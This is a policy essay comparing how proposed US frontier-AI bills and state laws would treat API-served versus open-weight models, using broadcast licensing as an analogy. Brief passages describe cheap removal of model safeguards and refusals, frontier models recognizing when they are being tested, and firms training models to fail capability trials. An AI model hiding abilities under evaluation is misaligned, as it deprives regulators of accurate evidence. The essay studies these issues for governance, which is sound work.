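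The July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". API customers can use a model, and people who download it can also modify and copy it, so both channels count as deployment. The definition does not mention payment, so free downloads probably count too. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deployment.

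A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of certain risk assessments. Because the developer can publish the report and the weights at the same time, officials who find something alarming in the report may be too late to stop the release.

The developer must report again if it makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API twelve days before it released the weights. If the bill had been law and had covered that model, Moonshot would probably have owed one report in October and another in November.

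This is a sensible use of a channel-based trigger, because a risk assessment that relied on the provider's filters is out of date once the weights are public.

The July text is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. It counts the computing used for the original training and for any fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student who spends $200 removing a frontier model's safeguards could be read as becoming a frontier developer, or as not having trained a frontier model at all. The European Commission avoids this problem by setting a minimum amount of computing for modifications, and the student would fall below it.

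### Duties that grow with the company

The July text divides frontier developers into three tiers. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone above the compute threshold | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
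| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organization to assess its safety measures continually |

None of these tiers depends on delivery channel. But a company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier, and one that gives its model away may have little revenue. Suppose a startup spends $2 billion of its investors' money on a model, publishes the weights and earns $30 million from support contracts. It would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Its transparency report might also omit catastrophic risks, because the report only has to include assessments that a developer makes under its framework. A company that sold access to an equally capable model would probably earn more than $50 million and have many more duties.

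This would matter less for Meta or Alibaba, which have large revenues from other businesses. Still, dropping the revenue test for developers that publish weights would close the gap.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement of who owns and runs the company. This is registration rather than licensing, because the government cannot reject a properly completed statement on the grounds that it thinks a model is dangerous. The bill instead licenses the organizations, or verifiers, that assess the very large developers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy group Fathom, argues in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The risk is that developers will choose lenient verifiers. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest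 rules, and the government must generally revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

Verifiers must report at least every six months. The developer of a hosted model can act on each report by tightening its filters or closing accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can use the reports to improve its next model but can do little about copies of the current one.

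Incident reporting has a similar weakness. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. An API provider may find evidence of an attack in its own logs, while the developer of a downloaded model may learn of it from news reports.

### Emergency orders

The July version would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The risk must be of a single incident that would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the incident must be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out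 without meaningful human oversight.

A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer would get an expedited hearing where the government would have to prove its case. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

An emergency order would work well against an API. It could also make a developer take down the official files for published weights, but the sponsors' summary describes a power over frontier developers only. A cloud company that had never trained a frontier model could apparently keep selling access to another developer's model. Congress could fix this by extending the orders to hosts, though they still wouldn't reach private copies.

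Another question is how much it should count in a developer's favor that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. The AI Diffusion Rule took this into account when the rival's model was open-weight. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information only if people can already find similar information somewhere other than in a general-purpose AI model. This prevents developers from justifying each dangerous release by pointing to the last one. However, the bill's definition of weapons risks covers only help that is "not publicly available", so a developer might still argue that a rival's downloadable model had already made the same help public.

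### MONITOR requires approval, SAFE allows a veto

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would go further by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. This approval is a license like a broadcaster's, except that it covers a product instead of the use of a frequency. Independent organizations would do the evaluations, as in the FRONTIER Act. For downloadable weights, a license requirement would also have to survive the First Amendment objections that encryption researchers raised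 in the 1990s.

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 (Targeted News Service). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

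Requiring testing before internal use has no close parallel as a trigger in broadcasting, because a model that only its developer uses has no delivery channel to the public. This trigger would be especially useful for open-weight models, because officials could examine a model while only the developer had a copy.

The MONITOR and SAFE proposals differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer without approval has to wait. As Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE, a developer whose model meets the standards could release it unless the Secretary objected. The difference matters most for downloadable weights, because an objection after release would have almost no effect. Officials could therefore be tempted to object to the release of any weights they had not finished testing.

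### The dispute over open weights

Critics of the SAFE AI Act draft say it would require federal permission to publish a model and would make developers liable for versions that other people have altered.

The first complaint describes the MONITOR Act more accurately, since a power to block releases is not a general requirement to get permission. But a developer would still need to pass the government's tests and avoid a veto before publishing weights. The developer might find this hard to distinguish from a license, just as streaming services in Canada might find it hard to distinguish their registration and conditions from one.

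The second complaint depends on what counts as the developer's model. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone could download a model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent that then wipes a hospital's files. If the altered copy still counts as the developer's model, the developer could be liable for an accident it had no way to stop.

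The case for making the developer pay is that it chose to give up control and could foresee that someone would remove the safeguards, while the person who removed them may be impossible to find or unable to compensate the hospital. But almost any capable model can do harm after enough retraining, and a developer cannot test every change that strangers might make. Liability is easier to justify for a hosted model, because a provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer also runs the altered version and can shut it down.

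California's legislature tried to draw this line in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The original developer would have remained responsible for an altered copy unless somebody had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This would have protected the developer when someone else spent heavily on new abilities, but not when someone cheaply removed the safeguards. A better test might be whether the developer had checked how dangerous its model became after cheap fine-tuning, which it can do before release.

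The sponsors did not discuss open weights when they announced their outline on November 19, two weeks before releasing the draft. Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies should show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, a standard that would apply equally to downloadable models. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). These statements came before the criticism, so they do not answer it.

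The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor protects people from liability or penalties if they meet certain conditions, so its effect on safety depends on those conditions. A safe harbor that required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, including after fine-tuning, would reward careful releases and make the legal requirements clear to small laboratories. If it required only that the weights be published, a company could escape liability for a dangerous model by releasing it through the channel it controls least. The European Union avoids that result by ending its exemptions for open models at the threshold for systemic risk.

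### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Neither California's nor New York's requires approval before release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations, and a nearly identical definition of "deploy", so it covers downloads as well as APIs. All developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 does not specify whether releasing the weights of an existing model is a substantial modification, a gap that the FRONTIER Act would fill.

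New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on compute and company size. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. This fits a pattern CSIS found across the states, in which the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones that mirror the industry's own practices became law.

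The federal bills build on these laws. The Great American AI Act was the June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. It adopted many of the laws' safety provisions but added a revenue minimum for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could have escaped the draft entirely. The July bill removed the minimum from its lowest tier.

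### Dean Ball's "distribution mode"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has written a draft federal statute that calls the delivery channel a "distribution mode". The term covers open weights, open source, hosted inference (running a model on a server for customers) and on-device models, such as those that run on a phone. The FRONTIER Act's term "deploy" covers all of these without distinguishing between them. A separate term for the channel would let lawmakers require, for example, that a safety report state which channels the developer had considered.

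A law can define the delivery channel without making it the trigger for a license. The findings at the start of Ball's draft instead distinguish developers from the people who use or deploy their models. Ball wants one national framework for how developers design, train, evaluate and release models, because he thinks conflicting state rules burden startups and open-source communities in particular. States would keep their authority over uses and deployments. Publishing weights would therefore be mainly a federal matter, but a state could probably still regulate a company that runs those weights for customers.

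### Two equally capable models

Suppose two American companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Each company earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years. Their models are equally good at breaking into the control systems of water plants. Both models usually refuse to do so, but cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals. One company offers its model only through an API, which doesn't allow fine-tuning and has filters that catch nearly all requests for help with such attacks. The other plans to publish its weights.

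| | API-only model | Open-weight model | Could the government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Transparency report, safety framework, audit and registration | The same | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | The same | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests and safety standards | The same | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
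| California's SB 53 | Transparency report | The same | No |

The duties are the same in both columns, but the results may differ. Officials applying the MONITOR or SAFE proposals could reasonably accept the API because of its filters and reject the download. Under the FRONTIER Act, both companies could release their models as soon as they had completed the paperwork, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. An order issued a month after release would stop the API model but leave copies of the downloadable model in circulation.

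If the first company also decided to publish its weights, the FRONTIER Act would call for a new report. An approval system needs a similar rule, or a company could get approval for a well-filtered API and then use that approval to release the same model without the filters. The simplest solution is for each approval to name the channels it covers.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts have been introduced as bills, while the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

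Lawmakers also have to decide what happens to state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws while letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

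If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act today, most of its measures would still not apply for 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once. Open-weight models are only about three months behind closed ones, so developers could publish the weights of models much more capable than today's best before the government's regular tests began.

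## Where the broadcast comparison holds and where it fails

None of the bills in Congress would determine who needs permission by delivery channel alone. Lawmakers who wanted to follow broadcast law more closely would first have to decide whether APIs or downloadable weights correspond to a broadcast station, and they could reasonably choose either.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it acted much like a television station. Anyone with suitable equipment could receive the files, and Moonshot could not know where all the copies went. An API is like cable, because each customer has an account that the company can cut off. American law requires a license for the station but not for the cable channel, so by this analogy a developer would need a license to publish weights but not to run an API.

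But Moonshot's API also resembles a station. It transmits from machines in a known place, it works only while they keep running, and officials who can reach the operator can order it to switch off. The weights are then more like a DVD, which its owner can keep playing after the station that first showed the film has closed. Selling a DVD does not require a broadcast license, so on this reading only the API would need one.

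Policies and proposals differ on which delivery channel to restrict. The US order of June 2026 restricted API access while the export rules exempted published weights, which is roughly what one would expect if an API were treated like a broadcast station. Toh and Jain propose the reverse for the most capable models. They would allow vetted users hosted access and forbid public downloads.

Lawmakers therefore cannot use the comparison to decide which channel to license. It is more useful to identify the features that made broadcasting suitable for licensing and check which of them an API or a download shares.

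### Five features of broadcasting

A station sends the same program to everybody, so if a viewer complains, the FCC can watch exactly what he saw. A model behind an API writes a new answer for each request, and usually only the customer and the provider see it. To judge a model by its past output, as the FCC may judge a station, officials would need the provider to keep people's conversations and hand some of them over. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy directly, while monitoring a training run does not. Officials could send the model their own test questions instead, but they would learn only how it answers those questions.

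A broadcast program also stays the same after it reaches the viewer, whereas people who download a model can alter it. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to altered copies, which nobody has to test before using them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, a change that standard tests often fail to detect. The model that officials approve for release may therefore differ from the one people later run.

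An API keeps the model in use closer to the approved one, at least when the developer runs the API. A third-party host is harder to check. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the host's customers cannot know whether it is running the model it names or a modified substitute.

Spectrum scarcity has no counterpart in APIs or downloadable weights, because a million copies of Kimi do not interfere with each other. The chips that run models can be scarce, but buyers and sellers can settle who gets them, as Coase argued about frequencies.

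The software that people use to run models at home may be a closer parallel to cable. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs many open-weight models on ordinary computers. It can store each weight in 4 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in a normal computer's memory. In February 2026 the program's founding team joined Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, so one company now distributes many of the model files and employs the core developers of the software that opens them. If the company used this to shut out competitors, the government would have a reason to require fair treatment, as it did when cable operators controlled the wire into the home. That would not be a reason to license each model. Other programmers could also continue llama.cpp on their own, because it is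 open source.

Broadcast licenses expire, so the FCC can fairly safely let a station start and see how it behaves. A government could license an API in the same way, perhaps for a year at a time. Permission to publish weights has to rest on a forecast that covers methods nobody has invented yet. Ansari describes how a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when somebody connects it to tools and a lasting memory. Developers may work out how to do this well only after the weights are public.

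Finally, officials can find an unlicensed station. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that the agency looks for pirate radio with vehicles that carry direction-finding equipment. One station it shut down during his tenure was run from the attic of a Brooklyn tenement with an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. A pirate station has to send out a signal to reach an audience, and officials can trace that signal to the transmitter. An unlicensed public API would be similarly exposed, because customers have to be able to find it. But someone who runs a private copy of a model has no audience and sends out no signal for officials to trace.

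The largest models are a partial exception, because most people would have to rent the chips to run them. Ansari discusses proposals that cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. These checks are easier for training, which involves a few large customers running long jobs, than for running models, which involves huge numbers of small requests, often from other software.

An API thus has most of the features that make a license easy to enforce, and a download lacks them.

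### Wheeler's case against an AI license

Wheeler was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". Wheeler had run an agency that oversaw more than three million licenses, for everything from television stations to amateur radio, and the experience had made him skeptical.

His first objection is that a license keeps competitors out. In his account, companies with spectrum licenses turned this protection into economic power and then into political power, which they used to weaken the public duties that came with the license. He expected an AI license to do the same for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

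He also thought licensing would miss much of the problem, because anyone could adapt a free open model and run it without permission, which he called "pirate AI". Licensing the largest developers would do nothing about fraud or fake videos made with such models.

Wheeler preferred universal standards for the effects of AI, enforced by a new federal agency. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy. Its electronics gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC limits on interference, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it.

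The objection about competitors applies less to a safety license than to a frequency license. Giving one company a frequency means refusing it to others, but a safety license can be like a driver's license, available to anyone who passes the test. Still, the cost of passing can keep people out. If the required tests cost $5 million, Google could easily pay, while a university laboratory might have to give up.

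Licensing conditions can also exclude a channel without mentioning it. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma warn about licensing and certification schemes that open models could not satisfy. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users and correct faults after release would look neutral but would in practice forbid publishing weights.

When Wheeler made his point about pirates in 2024, he described open models as less powerful than the leading closed ones but good enough for many purposes. The best open models are now only months behind, so an unlicensed user can do much more. But unlike radio pirates, who can buy a transmitter, AI pirates depend on the few developers able to train a frontier model. A rule that applied before publication could therefore cut off their supply. However, it would bind only developers within the government's reach, and Hedlin (2026)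 observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

The FCC's approval of the Elmo toy may be a better precedent for weights than its licensing of stations. The agency approved the product before sale and did not have to supervise each toy afterward. But unlike a child with an Elmo, someone who downloads weights can retrain the model for harmful uses. A test for weights would therefore have to cover what the model can do after someone has altered it.

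### Less control later, stricter checks first

The best reply to Wheeler is that the delivery channel determines how much control remains after a model is released, so it can justify stricter checks before release. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety thresholds. They argue that if a certain level of hacking ability is too dangerous for a hosted model, a lower level should count as too dangerous for an open-weight one. They would also judge the open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do, since a skilled team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for others to use.

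Suppose that 100 people a month try to use a model to attack hospitals, and that it would enable ten of them to succeed. If the model is behind an API, the provider's filters stop nine of those ten each month. After three months the provider notices the attacks getting through and blocks those too, so only three ever succeed. If the same model is available for download, ten attacks succeed every month, or 120 in the first year. To keep the first year's total to three, the downloadable model would have to enable one-fortieth as many attacks.

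The result depends heavily on how well the provider's controls work. If its filters stopped only half of the attacks and it never noticed the rest, the API would allow 60 attacks in a year, and the download would allow only twice as many. A developer should therefore have to show that its controls work before it gets credit for keeping the weights on its own servers.

A difference in control matters most when the models are nearly equal in capability. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A regulator looking only at the scores would have had little reason to treat the two models differently.

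A developer can reasonably defend the release of a single model by showing that a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If every new model is allowed to be 5 percent more capable than the best one already available, the tenth could be 63 percent more capable than the model the series started from. Regulators could limit this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest rival.

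Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models and opposes a ban on open weights (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). In his statement, published by Anthropic, he worries that AI could help attackers make a pandemic virus quickly, while defenses would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. As under the federal bills, the same duty would apply to both channels, but the decisions could differ.

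### Opening a model in stages

If the danger of a release depends partly on the channel, a developer has options between full publication and none. Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, describes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would first give a limited group access through an API, so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. Next, the public would get monitored access. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these steps supported doing so.

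Only that last step is irreversible. Thinking Machines says the steps need not end in publication, and that a model it holds back today may become safe to release once defenses improve.

Thinking Machines did not take its own first model through this whole sequence in public. When it launched Inkling in July 2026, it put the weights on Hugging Face and offered the model through Tinker, its fine-tuning service (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). But it had already tested Inkling and given four outside organizations early access. It had also trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, to see what someone could do after removing the safeguards. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk.

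Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should allow or stop a model's move from one stage to the next. A company can use its own judgment for now, but a law would need a standard. Without one, officials could hold a model at the API stage indefinitely, and developers could rush through the stages in a week.

Tse and colleagues get somewhat closer to a standard by sorting models into three zones. A model is green if its risk would remain acceptable even with its safeguards removed. Its developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as release through an API or downloads for approved users only. A red model should not be released. They suggest that developers should often ask which channel is appropriate, rather than whether to release a model.

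Those decisions would mostly belong to developers, but Toh and Jain would give them to regulators, who would sort models into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. A model would go into the highest tier that any of its characteristics called for. For example, a company could not put a powerful hacking model in the learning tier by advertising it as a tutor for programming students. A model with moderate abilities could go into the frontier tier if it could act alone for long periods or obtain its own computing resources.

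For gated downloads, Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives data only to approved researchers. They also suggest letting researchers experiment with some models in a closed environment without receiving the weights. A leaked model would be harder to contain than most leaked medical data, because strangers could use the model immediately.

### What restrictions would cost

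The strongest objection from researchers is that outsiders have found important safety problems by studying open weights. Thinking Machines gives the example of refusal training, where researchers discovered that they could switch off a model's refusals by removing a single pattern from its internal calculations, and that the training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. They could not have found this through an ordinary API. A program for vetted researchers would preserve some of this work, but it may exclude the person who would find the next flaw, such as a student whom no committee would approve.

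Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, 2026, had competition as its main theme. It compared open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet, and asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted in ComplexDiscovery). The first 25 companies to sign included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune (2026)).

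Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, replied that scrutiny of these models could protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI then signed the letter. By August 2, the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

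Companies on both sides have money at stake. Developers of closed models would gain if the law kept free alternatives off the market, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run those alternatives. Their motives are a reason to have someone other than a competitor set the tests, though they do not show who is right.

Open weights also do not spread power as widely as the letter suggests. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes to llama.cpp and found that individual volunteers made about 65 percent of them in the early quarters but only about 30 percent by 2026. Hardware companies, other firms and the core team had taken over much of the work. Someone who downloads a model no longer depends on its developer, but still depends on the companies that make the chips and maintain the software.

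The privacy objection is that Toh and Jain's frontier tier would require providers to identify every user and record what they do, which could expose a hospital's patients or a lawyer's clients. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) says open models are important for analyzing sensitive data and for regulated professional work. A gated download would suit these users better than an API, because the developer would know which hospital had the model but the records would stay at the hospital. Officials would have to accept that they could not see how the hospital used the model.

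### Five triggers and five channels

Suppose a country wants to require a safety test for models that could help people break into computer networks, and must decide what triggers the requirement. The table shows how five possible triggers would work if each were used alone.

| Trigger | API | Third-party host | Gated download | Open weights | On-device model | How a firm might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
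| Channel: publishing weights | Misses | Misses the host | Depends on how strict the gate is | Catches | Misses if the weights stay locked in the device | Put a token gate on the download |
| Compute: more than 10^25 training operations | Catches the largest models | Catches the developer only | Catches the largest models | Catches the largest models | Usually misses | Use less computing in training and more for each answer |
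| Measured capability: success in a trial attack | Catches | Catches, unless the host runs an altered model | Catches | Catches, if testers remove the safeguards | Catches, if officials test small models too | Train the model to fail the trial |
| Users: more than a million a month | Catches popular services | Catches large hosts | Usually misses | Misses, because nobody can count users | Can count devices but not always use | Spread customers across several hosts |
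| Developer size: more than $500 million in revenue | Catches large firms | Misses a small developer with a large host | Catches large firms | Catches large firms | May miss a small supplier to a large manufacturer | Release the model through a small affiliate |

The channel trigger is easy to apply to a public download, but a developer could try to avoid it by asking for an email address and calling the download gated. The law would have to define a real gate, for example as one with verified identities and a limited list of recipients. A developer could also keep the weights and offer extensive fine-tuning on its own servers, as Tinker does by letting customers use their own data and training methods. The government should welcome hosted fine-tuning, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. If only APIs needed a license, firms would have a reason to publish their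 weights, and nobody could then monitor users or cut them off.

Compute is easy to estimate, but Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay under a compute threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute when the model answers. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts at each problem. Users of a downloaded model decide how many attempts to pay for, so the developer's training figure may greatly understate what a rich user can achieve.

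The compute trigger also misses nearly every model that runs on a phone. Training a model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly one-fiftieth of the threshold. Most such models are probably harmless, but the trigger would also miss any that were dangerous.

Measured capability is the only trigger in the table that tracks the danger across all five channels, but it is also the hardest to administer. Somebody has to decide which models to test before knowing which are dangerous, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A developer could also split an ability between two products by selling a model that fails the trial attack and, separately, the software tools it needs to succeed. Testers would therefore need to try the model with the best tools available.

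User numbers are a good guide to harms that grow with the audience, which is why Germany uses them for broadcasting. They are a poor guide to hacking, since one user can do great damage. They are also hard to establish for open weights. One download by a cloud company may serve a million people, while one programmer may download the same file ten times, so a legal duty based on user numbers would need better figures than download counts. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its documentation covered safety. Popularity alone evidently does not push developers to document risks. Only 21 percent of the models had an acceptable use policy.

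Basing the rules on developer size spares small firms the cost of testing, and officials can check a developer's size from its accounts. But size has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A large company could also avoid the rules by publishing a model through a small affiliate, unless the law combines the revenue of firms under the same owner, as Canada's streaming rules do.

Triggers that apply only to developers do not cover third-party hosts, although these hosts are often the only companies that can still supervise an open-weight model. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that hosts may already offer customers security controls and contractual protections. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But Ansari also found that this readiness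 assumes a cooperative host, and that none of the twenty would be adequate against a host run by a capable government.

A country could use two triggers in sequence. Any developer that used more than, say, 10^24 operations to train a model would have to test it, and the results would determine which channels the developer could use. An applicant that wanted only an API would have to show that its filters worked, while one that wanted to publish the weights would have to show what the model could do without them. Hosts would still need their own duties. Some dangerous models would fall below the compute threshold, so officials would need a power like the European Commission's to single out smaller models, and they would have to use it before the developer published the weights.
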